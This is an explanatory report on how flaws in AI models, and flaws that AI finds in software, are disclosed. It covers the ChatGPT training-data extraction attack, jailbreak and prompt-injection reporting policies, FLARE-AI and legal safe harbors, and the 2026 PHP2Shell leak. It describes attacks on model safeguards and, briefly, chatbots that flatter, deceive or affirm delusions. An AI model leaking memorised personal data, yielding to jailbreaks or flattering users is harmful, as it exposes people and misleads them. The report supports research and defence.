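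There are also few embedded assessors, and the company chooses them. Irene Solaiman, head of policy at the AI platform Hugging Face, said that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access. Outsiders can repeat a test on a released model without seeing the company's files, though they may need a safe harbor to protect them from a ban or a lawsuit.

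## Outside researchers who report flaws in AI models

In July 2023, researchers from Google DeepMind and five universities spent about $200 on queries and got ChatGPT to output some of the text that OpenAI had trained it on. Their paper, *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2023), reports that they recovered more than 10,000 different passages, including paragraphs from novels, complete poems, bits of code and an email signature with somebody's contact details. In a sample of outputs that they checked, 16.9% contained personal information that the model had memorised.

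The researchers found the flaw on 11 July but did not realise at first that the strange text the model produced was training data. In early August several other people posted about the same trick, also without realising this. On 30 August the researchers told OpenAI about the flaw and gave it 90 days, a common disclosure window for software, before publishing in late November.

By then OpenAI had blocked the trick. 404 Media's *Google Researchers' Attack Convinces ChatGPT to Reveal Its Training Data* reports that ChatGPT refused when a reporter tried it. 404 Media also reported that ChatGPT had begun to flag the request as a violation of its terms of service, so a researcher who checked the fix would risk breaking OpenAI's rules.

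The wait before publication was reasonable because the attack was easy to copy and OpenAI could act on it. A much longer wait would have been hard to defend, since the trick was already circulating. But OpenAI's fix did not remove the memorised text. When Nasr and colleagues prompted ChatGPT in a more ordinary way with the 1,000 longest leaked passages, it completed only 3.5% of them correctly. A closely related OpenAI model that was not trained for conversation completed 75%. ChatGPT's training as an assistant had mostly hidden the text. In their post, *Extracting Training Data from ChatGPT*, the researchers pointed out that blocking one exploit is much easier than fixing the weakness behind it.

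### How AI flaws differ from software bugs

The standard software procedure suited this case unusually well because it involved one company and one product, and nobody would defend a chatbot that gives out strangers' contact details. Many AI flaws are less straightforward. Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee (2024) argue in *Coordinated Disclosure for AI* that machine-learning models need their own disclosure process.

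There may be no patch for a flaw reported in an AI model. A programmer can correct a faulty line of code, but a model's developer has to retrain the model or add a filter. A filter may miss a reworded version of the request it was meant to block, and retraining may change the model's behaviour elsewhere.

Developers can also struggle to tell whether a fix worked, because a model may answer the same question differently each time. Suppose a chatbot gives dangerous advice about a medicine in 12 of 200 attempts, or 6%. The developer makes a change, asks the question 20 more times and gets only safe answers. If the change did nothing, the chance of 20 safe answers in a row would still be 0.94²⁰, or about 29%. The developer would need about 50 safe answers in a row to bring that chance below 5%. A report that includes the number of attempts is therefore much more useful than one that mentions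 only that the chatbot gave bad advice.

People also disagree about severity. A stolen password is plainly a security problem, but a chatbot that flatters its users may seem dangerous to one person and merely annoying to another. When someone reports a jailbreak, a way to get a model to do what its safeguards should prevent, the developer usually decides how serious it is. In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, AI safety researchers Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) complain that developers often grade these reports by unpublished criteria that differ between companies. They welcome a severity scale for jailbreaks related to cyberattacks, which Anthropic had recently published with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others.

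One flaw may affect several companies' models, because developers use similar methods and data. The finder has to work out whom to tell and persuade each company to act. Piao, Li and Woods (2025), in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, mention an earlier team that reported the same weakness to several providers of language software. The team got little response, and most of the providers did not fix the weakness at the time.

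Piao and colleagues also set out the opposing view, that AI vulnerabilities are no different from other software vulnerabilities. If a command makes a product leak customers' data, the company should fix the flaw whether it is in a database or a language model. This argument is persuasive for leaks and break-ins, where the harm is the same as in other software. It is little help with flattery or false statements, which older software could rarely produce.

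### Transluce's two categories

Transluce, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, uses different rules for these two kinds of problem. Transluce's *Responsible Disclosure Policy*, which dates from August 2026, defines a security vulnerability by three conditions:

- It is reproducible, clearly defined and widely agreed to be undesirable.
- Malicious people could exploit it to cause concrete harm in the near term.
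- A specific technical fix exists and is feasible.

Transluce generally tells the developer about such a vulnerability first. If the system is publicly available, Transluce will generally publish the vulnerability within 60 days unless both sides agree to wait and the developer is making a real effort to fix it. Transluce may also warn other developers whose systems could have the same weakness.

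Most other problems count as behavioural flaws, such as flattery, manipulation, deception, or bad responses to people in a mental health crisis. For these, Transluce decides case by case whether to give the developer advance notice. It considers whether a fix exists, whether the developer is likely to implement it in time, and whether a period of secrecy would help or harm the public.

The ChatGPT leak would probably have counted as a security vulnerability. Under a 60-day limit, the public would have heard about it at the end of October 2023, about a month earlier than it did. If Transluce instead found a chatbot that agreed with users' paranoid delusions, there might be no quick fix. Attackers would gain little from reading about the flaw, while families could steer users to a safer product, so Transluce might publish at once.

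The third condition is awkward because a dangerous weakness that nobody knows how to fix does not meet it, and so carries no presumption of advance notice. For the worst of these cases, Transluce has an exception that lets it withhold details that would mainly help malicious people. It may also hold back some test examples so that it can later check whether a developer has solved the general problem or only blocked the published examples.

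Another exception lets Transluce publish without warning the developer if the developer offers no safe harbor or has repeatedly retaliated against researchers. This gives companies a reason to treat researchers decently, but if Transluce published a serious vulnerability this way, the developer's customers would bear much of the risk. Confidentiality agreements that Transluce signs in return for special access also override the policy. This exception matters more now that Transluce works as an embedded assessor at OpenAI.

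### Proposals for a common reporting system

A policy like Transluce's applies to one organisation's staff. Independent researchers often don't know where to report a flaw, or whether the developer will thank them or close their account. In 2025, *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, by 34 authors from 24 organisations, proposed a common system for reporting flaws. Longpre and Appel, two of the 34, describe its three main parts in *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting*, a summary on a Stanford website.

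The first is a standard flaw report. It includes the system's name, the time of the test, a description of the flaw, steps to reproduce it, and the policy it breaches. If the flaw is in a model's output, the report should also give how often the bad output appears. For the chatbot with the dangerous medical advice, the researcher would report 12 failures in 200 attempts and include the questions, so that the developer can repeat the test and compare results.

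Longpre and Appel want developers to promise a safe harbor, meaning that a company would not take legal action against a researcher without evidence that the researcher had broken its published rules for testing. The company would also run a reporting programme that let researchers send reports anonymously and follow their progress, and perhaps paid for good ones. Many companies offer only an email address. These programmes would accept reports of safety problems as well as security ones.

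The third part is a Disclosure Coordination Center, which would pass each report to everyone who could help fix the flaw, including model developers, companies that build apps on the models and websites that host them. It would set the disclosure window for sensitive flaws, handle requests to extend it and eventually inform the public. Software already has such a body, the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) at Carnegie Mellon University, which has brought researchers and vendors together since 1988.

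The plan has some credibility with companies because its authors' affiliations include Google and Microsoft. They also include HackerOne and Bugcrowd, which run bug bounty programmes that pay outsiders for valid reports, and which could gain business if AI developers adopted the plan. A coordination centre would also collect details of unfixed flaws in one place, where they could be stolen. Villasenor saw the same danger in a government database of companies' security plans.

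### FLARE-AI

Some of the same researchers have since built part of this system. In *FLARE-AI*, Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) first compared 12 existing systems for reporting AI flaws and incidents. They then consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations between June and August 2025, including nine people from AI developers and 14 academics. Some security researchers tried early versions by reporting real flaws they had already found.

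Existing forms for reporting flaws varied widely. OpenAI's security form on Bugcrowd had 7 fields, while a form from MITRE, a nonprofit that catalogues attacks on AI systems, had 53. Of the 12 systems, only 3 allowed anonymous reports, 9 allowed the reporter to publish, and 8 coordinated with other organisations. Many AI researchers did not know that OpenAI and Anthropic had reporting channels.

Even the long forms sometimes didn't ask for facts that developers need. Claude, for example, comes in several versions, and people reach it through Anthropic's website, its programming interface or other companies' products. A flaw may appear in only one of these, but most forms asked just for the model's name. Only two forms asked whether the reporter had already published the flaw or was about to, although that largely determines how quickly the developer must act.

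FLARE-AI is a free, open-source web form that tries to collect more information without asking everyone for all of it. It begins with three yes-or-no questions:

1. Has the flaw already caused harm?
2. Could someone with bad intentions use it?
3. Does it involve child sexual abuse material?

If the reporter answers yes to the third question, the form directs them to the proper authorities and does not accept the material, because possessing or sending it can be a crime. Otherwise, the first two answers determine which questions come next. Only six fields are required, and a detailed report can have up to 30.

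The form then produces a file that both people and computers can read. The form suggests recipients based on the affected product, and the reporter can choose among developers, government agencies and public databases of AI incidents. The reporter can also download the file and send it privately. FLARE-AI does not store reports by default, so it avoids some of the risk of a central database.

Adoption of FLARE-AI has barely begun. It was a working demonstration that delivered reports to only a few organisations when *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* (Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre, 2026) announced its launch on 1 July. Researchers had to send reports to all other organisations themselves. In August, Barton-Cooper and Gleave still called it early-stage and noted that it depends on developers choosing to take part. Staff from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google advised on the design,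 but that does not oblige their companies to act on the reports.

FLARE-AI's most useful connection so far is probably to CERT/CC. According to Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms*, CERT/CC specialists review reports that arrive through FLARE-AI and, if a report warrants it, arrange disclosure with all the affected companies. They can also give a flaw a public identification number, as they do for software vulnerabilities. Without wide adoption, FLARE-AI would only add another form to fill in, and Longpre and colleagues have not yet measured whether it leads to more reports or faster fixes.

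### What AI companies say they will accept

A better reporting form doesn't help if the company refuses the report. Piao and colleagues at the University of Edinburgh studied which reports companies promise to accept. They drew 264 AI vendors from product directories published by the research firm Gartner. The vendors ranged from makers of large models to companies selling AI apps and data tools. The researchers searched company websites, bug bounty platforms and search engines for each vendor's reporting policy, and found 168 documents.

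Only 48 vendors mentioned AI vulnerabilities. The researchers divided those policies into 422 short extracts and sorted them by topic. As a check, two of them sorted the same 100 extracts separately and mostly agreed. They also used archived web pages to trace how the policies had changed up to August 2025. In a revised version of the study from January 2026, they put the vendors into three groups:

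| Group | Vendors | Share | What it includes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proactive | 46 | 17% | Policies that say how to report AI flaws |
| Silent | 115 | 44% | Reporting channels with no policy on AI flaws |
| Restrictive | 103 | 39% | No reporting channel, or a ban on AI reports |

The label "restrictive" is slightly misleading, because only seven of the 103 vendors in that group explicitly refused AI reports. For the other 96, the researchers could find no channel for reports of any kind. Many of these may be young companies that have not yet written a policy. "Silent" companies may accept AI reports in practice. Cursor, which makes a programming assistant, did not mention AI flaws in its policy but has fixed some. The study is therefore better evidence of what a researcher can find out before making a report than of how companies respond to one.

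The details are more revealing than the groups. Piao and colleagues counted how often policies accepted or excluded particular flaws:

| Flaw | Accepted | Excluded |
|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised access to data | 9 | 0 |
| Copying a model by querying it | 9 | 1 |
| Prompt injection (hidden instructions that hijack a model) | 10 | 4 |
| Harmful or insecure output | 10 | 12 |
| Jailbreaks | 3 | 8 |
| False statements | 1 | 6 |

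Companies readily accept reports of flaws that resemble ordinary security problems or threaten their own property, but are much less willing to accept reports about their models' output. Discrimination, toxic content and misinformation made up 41% of the public incidents involving these vendors, but only 5% of the vendors accepted reports of such problems. The incident figures come largely from news stories, which probably cover a chatbot's offensive remark more often than a quietly repaired data leak, but the mismatch is too large for news coverage alone to explain.

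Companies that pay for AI flaws usually pay the same as for other flaws of equal severity. This was true of 20 of 33 bounty programmes with public prices, while nine paid more for AI flaws and four paid less. Rewards have risen since then. Ticong (2026), in *OpenAI Expands AI Security Testing and Raises Bug Bounties*, reports that OpenAI raised its top reward for exceptional critical flaws to nearly $172,000 in November. Higher rewards should attract skilled people, but companies pay only for the flaws they have chosen to include in their programmes.

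### Legal risks for researchers

Testing a model's safeguards usually means asking it for something that the developer's terms of service forbid, so a researcher can break the terms before finding any flaw. The terms may also prohibit "reverse engineering" or automated data collection, though a careful study may need thousands of automated queries.

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US anti-hacking law, punishes people who access a computer without authorisation or go beyond the access they have. In 2022 the Justice Department announced that it would no longer charge good-faith security researchers under the Act. But Ilona Cohen, HackerOne's chief legal and policy officer, said in CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research* that the policy does not necessarily apply to all AI research. It is least clear whether the policy covers research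 that has little to do with security, such as testing whether a chatbot encourages eating disorders. The policy also restrains only federal prosecutors, so companies can still sue.

Outside researchers may also face claims under copyright law. Section 1201 of the US Digital Millennium Copyright Act prohibits bypassing technical measures that control access to copyrighted works, including software, and a developer might argue that a model's safeguards are such a measure. An exemption covers good-faith security research, and HackerOne's *Safe Harbor* lists several calls to extend it to AI research, including one from a chairman of the US Senate's intelligence committee.

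For most researchers, losing an account is a more likely penalty than a lawsuit, because the company can impose it without going to court. Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* says that AI companies often block safety research through their terms of service or by suspending people who report flaws. In a talk, *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation & Red Teaming*, Longpre said that researchers without connections at the leading companies fear losing their accounts and their chances of a job there. Companies run access programmes that give explicit permission, but they choose who gets in, so the people who test the models may be the ones the companies already know.

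HackerOne (2026) launched a standard safe harbor for AI research in January. A company that adopts it agrees to treat good-faith AI research as authorised, to refrain from legal action and to waive some restrictive terms of service. It also promises to support a researcher if someone else brings a claim over authorised work. This is a real improvement for people who test safety and not just security, but it has several limits:

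- Adoption is voluntary. New programmes on HackerOne get the company's older safe harbor for security research automatically, but have to select the AI version themselves.
- It covers only systems that the company owns or controls. If a start-up builds a chatbot on another developer's model, its promise does not bind that developer.
- It does not widen the list of products that a bounty programme covers. A company can adopt it and still leave its chatbot off the list.

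Legislators could give researchers firmer protection, but US states have not done so. Disclose.io, which promotes legal protection for security researchers, examined ten frontier AI bills, four of them now law, in seven states. Its report, *What Ten State AI Bills Mean for Security Research* (2026), found no safe harbor for good-faith researchers who use a frontier model to test other systems. The report did not address people who test the model itself. None of the bills makes researchers liable, but Disclose.io is concerned that developers with a legal duty to reduce the risk of cyberattacks will refuse more requests from legitimate testers, who ask for much the same help as attackers.

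Disclose.io presents this as an inference, and it is a cautious one, since developers refused such requests before any of the bills existed. It singles out Connecticut's law as better drafted because that law defines a cyberattack as access without authorisation, which excludes authorised tests. Developers can still refuse them.

### Why developers limit reports, and how researchers respond

Developers have practical reasons for leaving AI behaviour out of their bounty programmes. OpenAI's policy stated that problems with a model's behaviour "are not standalone vulnerabilities that can be fixed directly". Meta excluded flaws that nobody could reproduce consistently. Google noted that a jailbreak affects only the user's own session and that preventing all jailbreaks may be impossible. A bounty programme also needs a rule for which reports deserve payment, because a company could receive thousands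 of screenshots of a chatbot being rude or wrong.

These are good reasons not to pay for every bad answer, but weaker reasons to have no proper reporting channel. Barton-Cooper and Gleave dispute that repairs always take years of research, since some methods can block a whole class of jailbreaks from a few examples. Google's point about sessions applies to a user who gets a model to swear, but not to one who gets help to hurt somebody else. A company can also learn from a flaw it cannot yet fix. Piao and colleagues suggest that companies at least track safety problems through a separate channel, and several companies already offer one without rewards.

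A reporting channel works only if someone reads the reports. In October 2025 Barton-Cooper emailed xAI about a serious weakness in its safeguards, using the company's address for such problems, and received only an automated reply. Barton-Cooper and Gleave suspect that fear of lawsuits contributes to such silence, because a record of known dangers could help prove negligence. That is possible, but a busy or badly organised team would explain the silence just as well. Ignoring reports also gives a company little legal protection, since the sender keeps a copy.

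Non-disclosure agreements are easier to justify, because a working jailbreak can be dangerous and a developer needs time to respond before others learn how to use it. OpenAI and Anthropic both require confidentiality in their bounty programmes for jailbreaks on the most dangerous subjects. But Anthropic's terms cover even flaws it has already fixed, unless it consents to disclosure. It is also unclear whether a participant may warn another developer whose model has the same weakness. Katie Moussouris, who created Microsoft's first bug bounty, asks why anyone would sign such an agreement just to tell an organisation what is wrong with it.

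Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose a narrower agreement. Researchers would keep the exact prompts and harmful outputs secret, but could describe their work in general terms once the flaw was fixed or a deadline had passed. They could also inform governments and other affected developers at any time. This would keep secret nearly everything an attacker could use. The company would mainly lose the power to hide embarrassing results, and avoiding embarrassment is not a safety reason for secrecy. Developers could also pass warnings to each other through their own exchanges, but outsiders would have to trust that they did.

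Account bans are harder to deal with. A company that monitors its service may see the same forbidden request from a criminal and from a researcher, and anyone can claim to be a researcher after getting caught. A promise not to sue doesn't prevent a ban. Letting researchers register an account before testing, and appeal to a person if the company suspends it, would help. But registration would exclude people who need anonymity, so companies would still have to accept reports from people they cannot identify.

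In 2026 Anthropic opened a less restrictive channel for reporting one kind of flaw, jailbreaks that get its Fable 5 model to help with cyberattacks. Anyone can send a report without signing a non-disclosure agreement, publish it at a time agreed with Anthropic, and tell other developers about the same weakness. Anthropic does not pay for these reports. It set up the channel after the US government had reportedly cut off access to Fable 5 over its cyber capabilities. Barton-Cooper and Gleave think this pressure, more than the severity of the risk, explains why the company is more open about cyberattacks than about other dangerous subjects.

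## Software flaws found by AI and the PHP release of October 2026

AI companies also report flaws in other people's software. Their models find vulnerabilities in open-source programs faster than the maintainers, many of whom are unpaid, can fix them. This strains the usual practice of reporting a flaw privately and publishing it later. In October 2026, news of two flaws in PHP, a programming language used by roughly 70% of websites, leaked two days before a fix was due to be released.

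### What a 90-day wait assumed

Before 2026, maintainers typically had 90 days to fix a reported flaw, and the prospect of publication gave them a reason to act. According to Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026), such rules were based on the assumptions that fixes moved at human speed and that nobody else was likely to find the same flaw in the meantime. The second assumption matters because secrecy cannot protect users from an attacker who has found the flaw independently.

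Two studies from 2017 estimated how often people rediscover a flaw. *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, by Ablon and Bogart of the RAND Corporation, examined about 200 flaws that their holders had kept secret, and estimated that outsiders find and disclose 5.7% of such flaws within a year. *Taking Stock*, by Herr, Schneier and Morris, examined more than 4,300 reported flaws in web browsers, Android and an encryption library, and put the yearly rediscovery rate at 15% to 20%. Popular products attract more people looking for flaws, which may explain part of the gap. Both estimates predate AI models that can search for flaws, so they are now mainly of historical interest. Anthropic says it sees more rediscovery as models improve, but gives no rate.

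An invented example shows why the rate matters. Suppose there is a 40% chance that someone else finds a flaw within 90 days, and that the risk is the same every day. Over 30 days the chance is 1 − 0.6^(1/3), or about 16%. The shorter window cuts the risk by more than half, but only if users have a fix by day 30. If they don't, attackers can read about a flaw they can still exploit.

### From 37,966 candidates to 629 patches

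Anthropic (2026) publishes a dashboard of the vulnerabilities its Claude models have found in open-source software. On 2 November it showed these totals for the previous year:

| Stage | Findings |
|---|---|
| Candidates from the models | 37,966 |
| Candidates that outside security firms reviewed | 6,376 |
| Findings the firms confirmed | 6,009 |
| Reports to maintainers after the firms' review | 1,862 |
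| Reports straight to maintainers, without the outside check | 3,225 |
| All reports to maintainers | 5,087 |
| Reports that maintainers acknowledged | 3,635 |
| Flaws that Anthropic knows have a patch | 629 |

A candidate can be any crash or suspected vulnerability. Six outside firms try to reproduce the candidates, rate their severity and write up the real ones. They confirmed 94.2% of those they reviewed, but the rate could be quite different for the 31,590 they haven't reviewed, because Anthropic prioritizes findings that look serious. The firms also count a bug as real if someone has already reported it or if its maintainers are unlikely to fix it.

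Anthropic says human review limits the number of reports. The firms had confirmed 4,147 more findings than Anthropic had reported through them. Some of these may be duplicates, but Anthropic says many real bugs are waiting because it and its partners lack the capacity to report them. Anthropic also sent a larger number of findings directly to maintainers, in some cases because they had asked for unchecked results. These reports may include false alarms, so the maintainers have to do more of the checking themselves.

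By May 2026 Anthropic had reported 1,596 flaws and knew of 97 patches, or 6%. By November it had reported about three times as many flaws and knew of more than six times as many patches, which raised the share to 12%. The comparison is only approximate because Anthropic later found many duplicates among its reports and stopped counting them (*About this dashboard*, 2026).

### Proving a finding without revealing it

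Most of the reported flaws are still secret, so outsiders cannot simply look them up to check Anthropic's totals. Anthropic's partial answer is to publish a hash of each finding. A hash is a string of characters that a program calculates from a document. The same document always gives the same hash, a change of one comma gives a completely different one, and there is no practical way to work back from the hash to the document. The procedure has three steps:

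1. Anthropic puts the details of a finding into a file with a fixed format. They include the project, the location of the bug, a description, the steps to reproduce it and the severity ratings so far.
2. It calculates the file's hash with a standard method called SHA-3-512 and adds the hash to a public ledger, which had 7,349 entries on 2 November.
3. When the disclosure window closes, it publishes the file. Anyone can then calculate the hash again and compare it with the ledger.

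If the two match, Anthropic had exactly this description when it published the hash. The company therefore cannot quietly change its original severity rating, or wait for someone else to reveal a bug and then claim to have found it first. Anthropic also leaves withdrawn entries in the ledger, so it cannot register thousands of guesses and then hide the ones that turn out to be wrong.

A matching hash does not show that the bug is real or serious. It also does not prove the date in the ledger, which comes from Anthropic's own records and can be earlier than the day the hash first appeared. Proving the date requires an archived copy of the ledger.

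### Maintainers' limited time

The patched share of 12% has several possible causes. The simplest is that maintainers have more reports than they can handle. Some reports are also recent, and a patch can take months to write and test. Some of the direct reports may be mistaken, maintainers may decide that a real bug isn't worth fixing, and Anthropic may have missed some patches. The totals don't show how much each cause contributes, or how many users have installed the patches that exist.

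*How the PHP Security Team Handles Your Reports* (Daubois, 2026), by a member of the team, says that this small group of volunteers and paid developers published 15 vulnerabilities between 1 July and mid-October. Over the same period, the team closed 106 reports that described no vulnerability, repeated an earlier report or could not be reproduced, and it still had a backlog.

AI has made reports much easier to write, but not as easy to check. Daubois notes that ruling out a crash that doesn't reproduce takes as long as confirming a real bug. The team welcomes AI-written reports if the sender has reproduced the problem and understands it. It also uses an OpenAI system to test claims and group reports with the same cause, but a person decides every case.

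PHP closed seven reports for every vulnerability it published, whereas Anthropic's reviewers confirmed 94.2% of findings. Part of the difference arises because PHP closes duplicates, while Anthropic's reviewers count them as real. The reviewers also try to reproduce each finding before a maintainer sees it, which few independent reporters can afford to do. Money for checking reports and writing fixes may therefore help more than another tool for finding bugs. OpenAI's *Patch the Planet* describes a programme that tries to provide both checking and fixes, with engineers from the security firm Trail of Bits working full-time with 19 open-source projects. The engineers had found hundreds of issues, but the projects had merged only dozens of patches.

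### Anthropic's shorter deadlines

On 16 November Anthropic announced shorter deadlines for flaws that it reports from 1 January 2027:

| | Reports before 2027 | Reports from 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Window for critical and high-severity flaws | 90 days | 30 days |
| Window for other flaws | 90 days | 45 days |
| Call in an outside coordinator if nobody replies | After 30 days | After 15 days |
| Wait after a patch before publishing full technical details | 45 days | 30 days |
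| Window for flaws that attackers are already using | 7 days | 7 days |

Anthropic argues that neither of the old assumptions still holds, because models can help write fixes and, once one model can find a bug, another is increasingly likely to find it too. It accepts that shorter deadlines may put more pressure on maintainers, so it promises to include guidance with every report, to add a possible patch where it can, and to agree on a manageable pace before sending many findings to one project.

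Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* allows several exceptions to the deadlines. Maintainers who are making progress can ask for 14 more days, Anthropic can adjust a deadline if a repair is exceptionally complex, and software in critical infrastructure can get a separate timetable. The new deadlines do not apply to AI findings that no person has reviewed, so they may not cover many of the reports that Anthropic sends directly.

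Anthropic has not always enforced its existing deadline. In November, some serious flaws it had reported more than 90 days earlier were still secret, and it gave the software's maintainers another 30 days to fix them. The extra time was probably sensible, but it shows that a shorter deadline does not by itself produce faster fixes.

OpenAI's *Outbound coordinated disclosure policy* (2025), by contrast, sets no strict timetable and says that the company usually publishes only with the maintainer's consent. OpenAI can publish without consent if attackers are using a flaw or if the maintainer is unlikely to act. This suits an overworked maintainer with a hard problem to fix, but users don't know how long they may go without a warning.

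### Two years from first signs to a fix for PHP

The PHP case is a useful test of both approaches. The PHP Foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026) explains that in 2024 PHP had its first outside security audit in years. While fixing one of the problems from that audit, a developer noticed the first signs of another. If a request reached PHP's memory limit at the wrong moment, PHP could leave half-finished data behind and later treat it as valid.

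The security team suspected that an attacker could exploit this but knew of no way to do it. It developed several fixes, but some would have broken existing websites or made it easier to crash a server, and others required changes to many add-ons that outside programmers maintain. The team made decisions by consensus and could not agree on a fix. Its few experts on this part of PHP also had other work. The repair stalled and restarted for months. The Foundation, a nonprofit that pays some of PHP's developers, calls the delay "a structural failure".

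On 30 July 2026 the security firm Calif began an audit of PHP under OpenAI's programme. On 11 August a Calif researcher reported that an attacker could use the memory problem to run code on a server. OpenAI independently reported the same underlying problem that day, and on 24 August the security company Wiz reported further ways to attack it.

Security researchers call this flaw and a related one PHP2Shell. The second flaw arises when a fatal error leaves PHP pointing to memory from an earlier request. Both can let an attacker run code without logging in. Researchers showed that the first flaw made this possible with default settings on Apache, a common web server, if PHP runs inside the server process. A single request could trigger that flaw before any of the website's own code ran.

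The August reports are good evidence that rediscovery has become more likely, because in 12 days two groups found a flaw that PHP's own experts had not been able to show was dangerous. The two groups were not entirely independent, since Calif was using an OpenAI model. But anyone else with a similar model might also have found the flaw, so the overlap strengthens the case for a shorter secrecy period.

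The repair gives weaker support to Anthropic's other argument, that AI makes fixes faster. It became the top priority for the Foundation's security staff, who eventually worked weekends and around the clock. They had help from OpenAI and others, yet the release came 71 days after Calif's report. Anthropic's new 30-day limit, plus the 14-day extension, would have run out on 24 September. A case like this would need the exception for unusually complex repairs, and most projects have much less money and outside help than PHP had.

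The 2024 delay also shows the drawback of having no deadline. Still, the demonstration of a working attack made the team act in August, and a deadline in 2024 would have forced it to choose among risky fixes for a danger nobody had yet demonstrated.

### The leak

The participants planned to release the fix on Thursday, 22 October. At about 15:00 UTC on Tuesday, the flaws' CVE identifiers, the numbers used to refer to known security flaws, began to circulate online. Threat Landscape's *PHP Core RCEs CVE-2026-109618 and CVE-2026-109619 Leak Early* (2026) traces the leak to a since-removed post on Hacker News, a discussion site. The post said that two flaws that would let attackers run code on PHP servers, both with the highest possible severity score, would be announced on 22 October. A post on X said that they reportedly affected every version since PHP 5. The security firm watchTowr then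 confirmed that the flaws were real.

Two months earlier, the PHP Foundation's *A guide for PHP project maintainers* (2026) had advised projects announcing a security release to give only its date, and never the affected component, the symptom or the versions. The leaked posts included the symptom and the versions. InfoQ's *AI Agents Are Disrupting Open Source Security Disclosure* (2026) reports Anil Madhavapeddy's argument that AI agents make secrecy before a release less effective because they can turn public clues into working attacks. He wants projects to write and release patches faster.

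Two participants then revealed more. *PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August* (Greig, 2026) reports the Foundation's account that Calif published a video of its attack by mistake. Calif deleted the video, but copies circulated and helped other people develop attacks. The Foundation also says the software distributor Chainguard published packages containing the fix early on Wednesday, without waiting for the others. Chainguard had received the patch in advance so that its customers could update promptly. Its packages let attackers study the fix while most PHP users still had no official release. Chainguard did not respond to Greig's request for comment.

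The Foundation brought the release forward by one day, to 21 October. It said it could not have gone faster because it was still packaging the fix. It had seen several supposed attack programs circulating on Tuesday evening, but none of the ones it identified worked.

Krazit (2026), in *How the security community found the PHP flaws*, describes the process as in some ways a model, but one that broke down at the critical moment. That seems fair, since the flaws stayed secret for ten weeks while the maintainers worked on a difficult repair, and the leak gave them one day less to prepare. Publishing the flaws in August would have left most websites exposed for those ten weeks with no patch.

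### What attackers did with the flaws

Slashdot's *PHP Readies Critical Security Updates to Patch Another RCE Flaw* (2026) called the PHP2Shell flaws "widely exploited" in November, but security companies' reports support a narrower conclusion.

People tried to use the flaws. InfoQ's *PHP Patches Two Critical RCE Flaws That Were Already Under Attack* (2026) reports that Amazon recorded an attempt four days before the release. If Amazon identified the traffic correctly, somebody tried one of the flaws about three days before the public leak. That person may have found it independently, heard about it privately or been one of the researchers in the secret effort. *PHP2Shell Patches Land as First Exploitation Attempts Hit Sensors* (Arghire, 2026) also reports that several security companies saw attempts before the patches came out.

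There is much less evidence of successful attacks. SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* (2026) describes successful attacks on servers that a researcher had left vulnerable as decoys. Constantin's *PHP flags a third PHP2Shell flaw and skips the emergency fix* (2026) reports that the security firm CYFIRMA had found a group linked to North Korea scanning 216 servers, including those of banks, airports and government agencies. CYFIRMA had not confirmed any mass compromise by the group. Another firm, Palo Alto Networks, withdrew its claim of an attack on a European agency.

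There is therefore good evidence of attempted attacks before the patch and of some successful attacks on decoys, but not of mass compromise. Some break-ins may have gone unnoticed, since the group CYFIRMA described scanned slowly to avoid setting off alarms.

On 23 October, after these patches, PHP announced a third flaw, which attackers could exploit only with an unusual combination of settings. PHP suggested turning one setting off and left the fix for a routine release. *PHP Patches Seven Critical RCE Vulnerabilities* (Arghire, 2026) reported that four weeks later PHP patched seven critical flaws that could let attackers run code. One resulted from an incomplete fix for PHP2Shell. *phpAfterShell Vulnerability Revives PHP2Shell's Attack Path* (Arghire, 2026) then described a flaw that reopened PHP2Shell's route of attack.

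The fix was still incomplete after ten weeks of intensive work, which is another reason to be cautious about very short deadlines. Researchers and attackers also learn from publication where to look next, so the maintainers' workload can grow after a release.

### Who should hear about a flaw first

OpenAI used the PHP experience to propose a procedure for critical flaws that affect many products. Zorz (2026), in *AI-found bugs are expected to rise*, describes five stages:

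1. Maintainers, researchers and technical partners confirm the flaw and build a fix. They also use AI models to look for ways around the fix and for related flaws.
2. Some affected organisations get early notice. A distributor might adapt the fix for an older version, and a security company might write rules that block the attack before it reaches a website.
3. The responders bring in governments. For PHP they contacted the White House and the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, among others.
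4. Once the fix and the publication plan are settled, the maintainers tell more distributors, hosting providers and operators.
5. After the patch comes out, the responders publish guidance and keep helping people install it.

OpenAI would choose the early recipients by how many people they protect, how long they need to prepare and whether they can keep a secret. Maintainers would have the final say, and each recipient would get only the details its work required. OpenAI also wants the group to reconsider the date if the flaw leaks or attackers begin using it.

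Each additional recipient makes a leak more likely. If each organisation independently has a 1% chance of leaking before the release, the chance of at least one leak is 1 − 0.99²⁰, or about 18%, with 20 organisations, and about 63% with 100. But a company such as Cloudflare, which filters traffic for many websites, can protect sites whose owners don't know about the flaw. OpenAI's *Patch the Planet* reports that Cloudflare, Wiz and others helped prepare protections before the PHP release.

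It therefore makes sense to tell the people who can write the fix first, then the few companies that can protect many others, and then everyone else, as late as possible while still leaving them time to prepare. A filtering company may need enough detail to recognise the attack, but not a working copy of it. Distributors need the patch, so they should get it close to the release and under clear rules. Maintainers could stop giving advance notice to a distributor that releases the patch early, although this would also hurt the distributor's customers.

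Early notice also gives the chosen companies a commercial advantage, because their customers are safer than those of their competitors. Zorz reports that OpenAI would apply the same criteria to comparable organisations. Publishing the list of recipients after each release would let others check whether it does. OpenAI has its own interests because it makes the models that find the flaws, so it is right that maintainers make the final choice.

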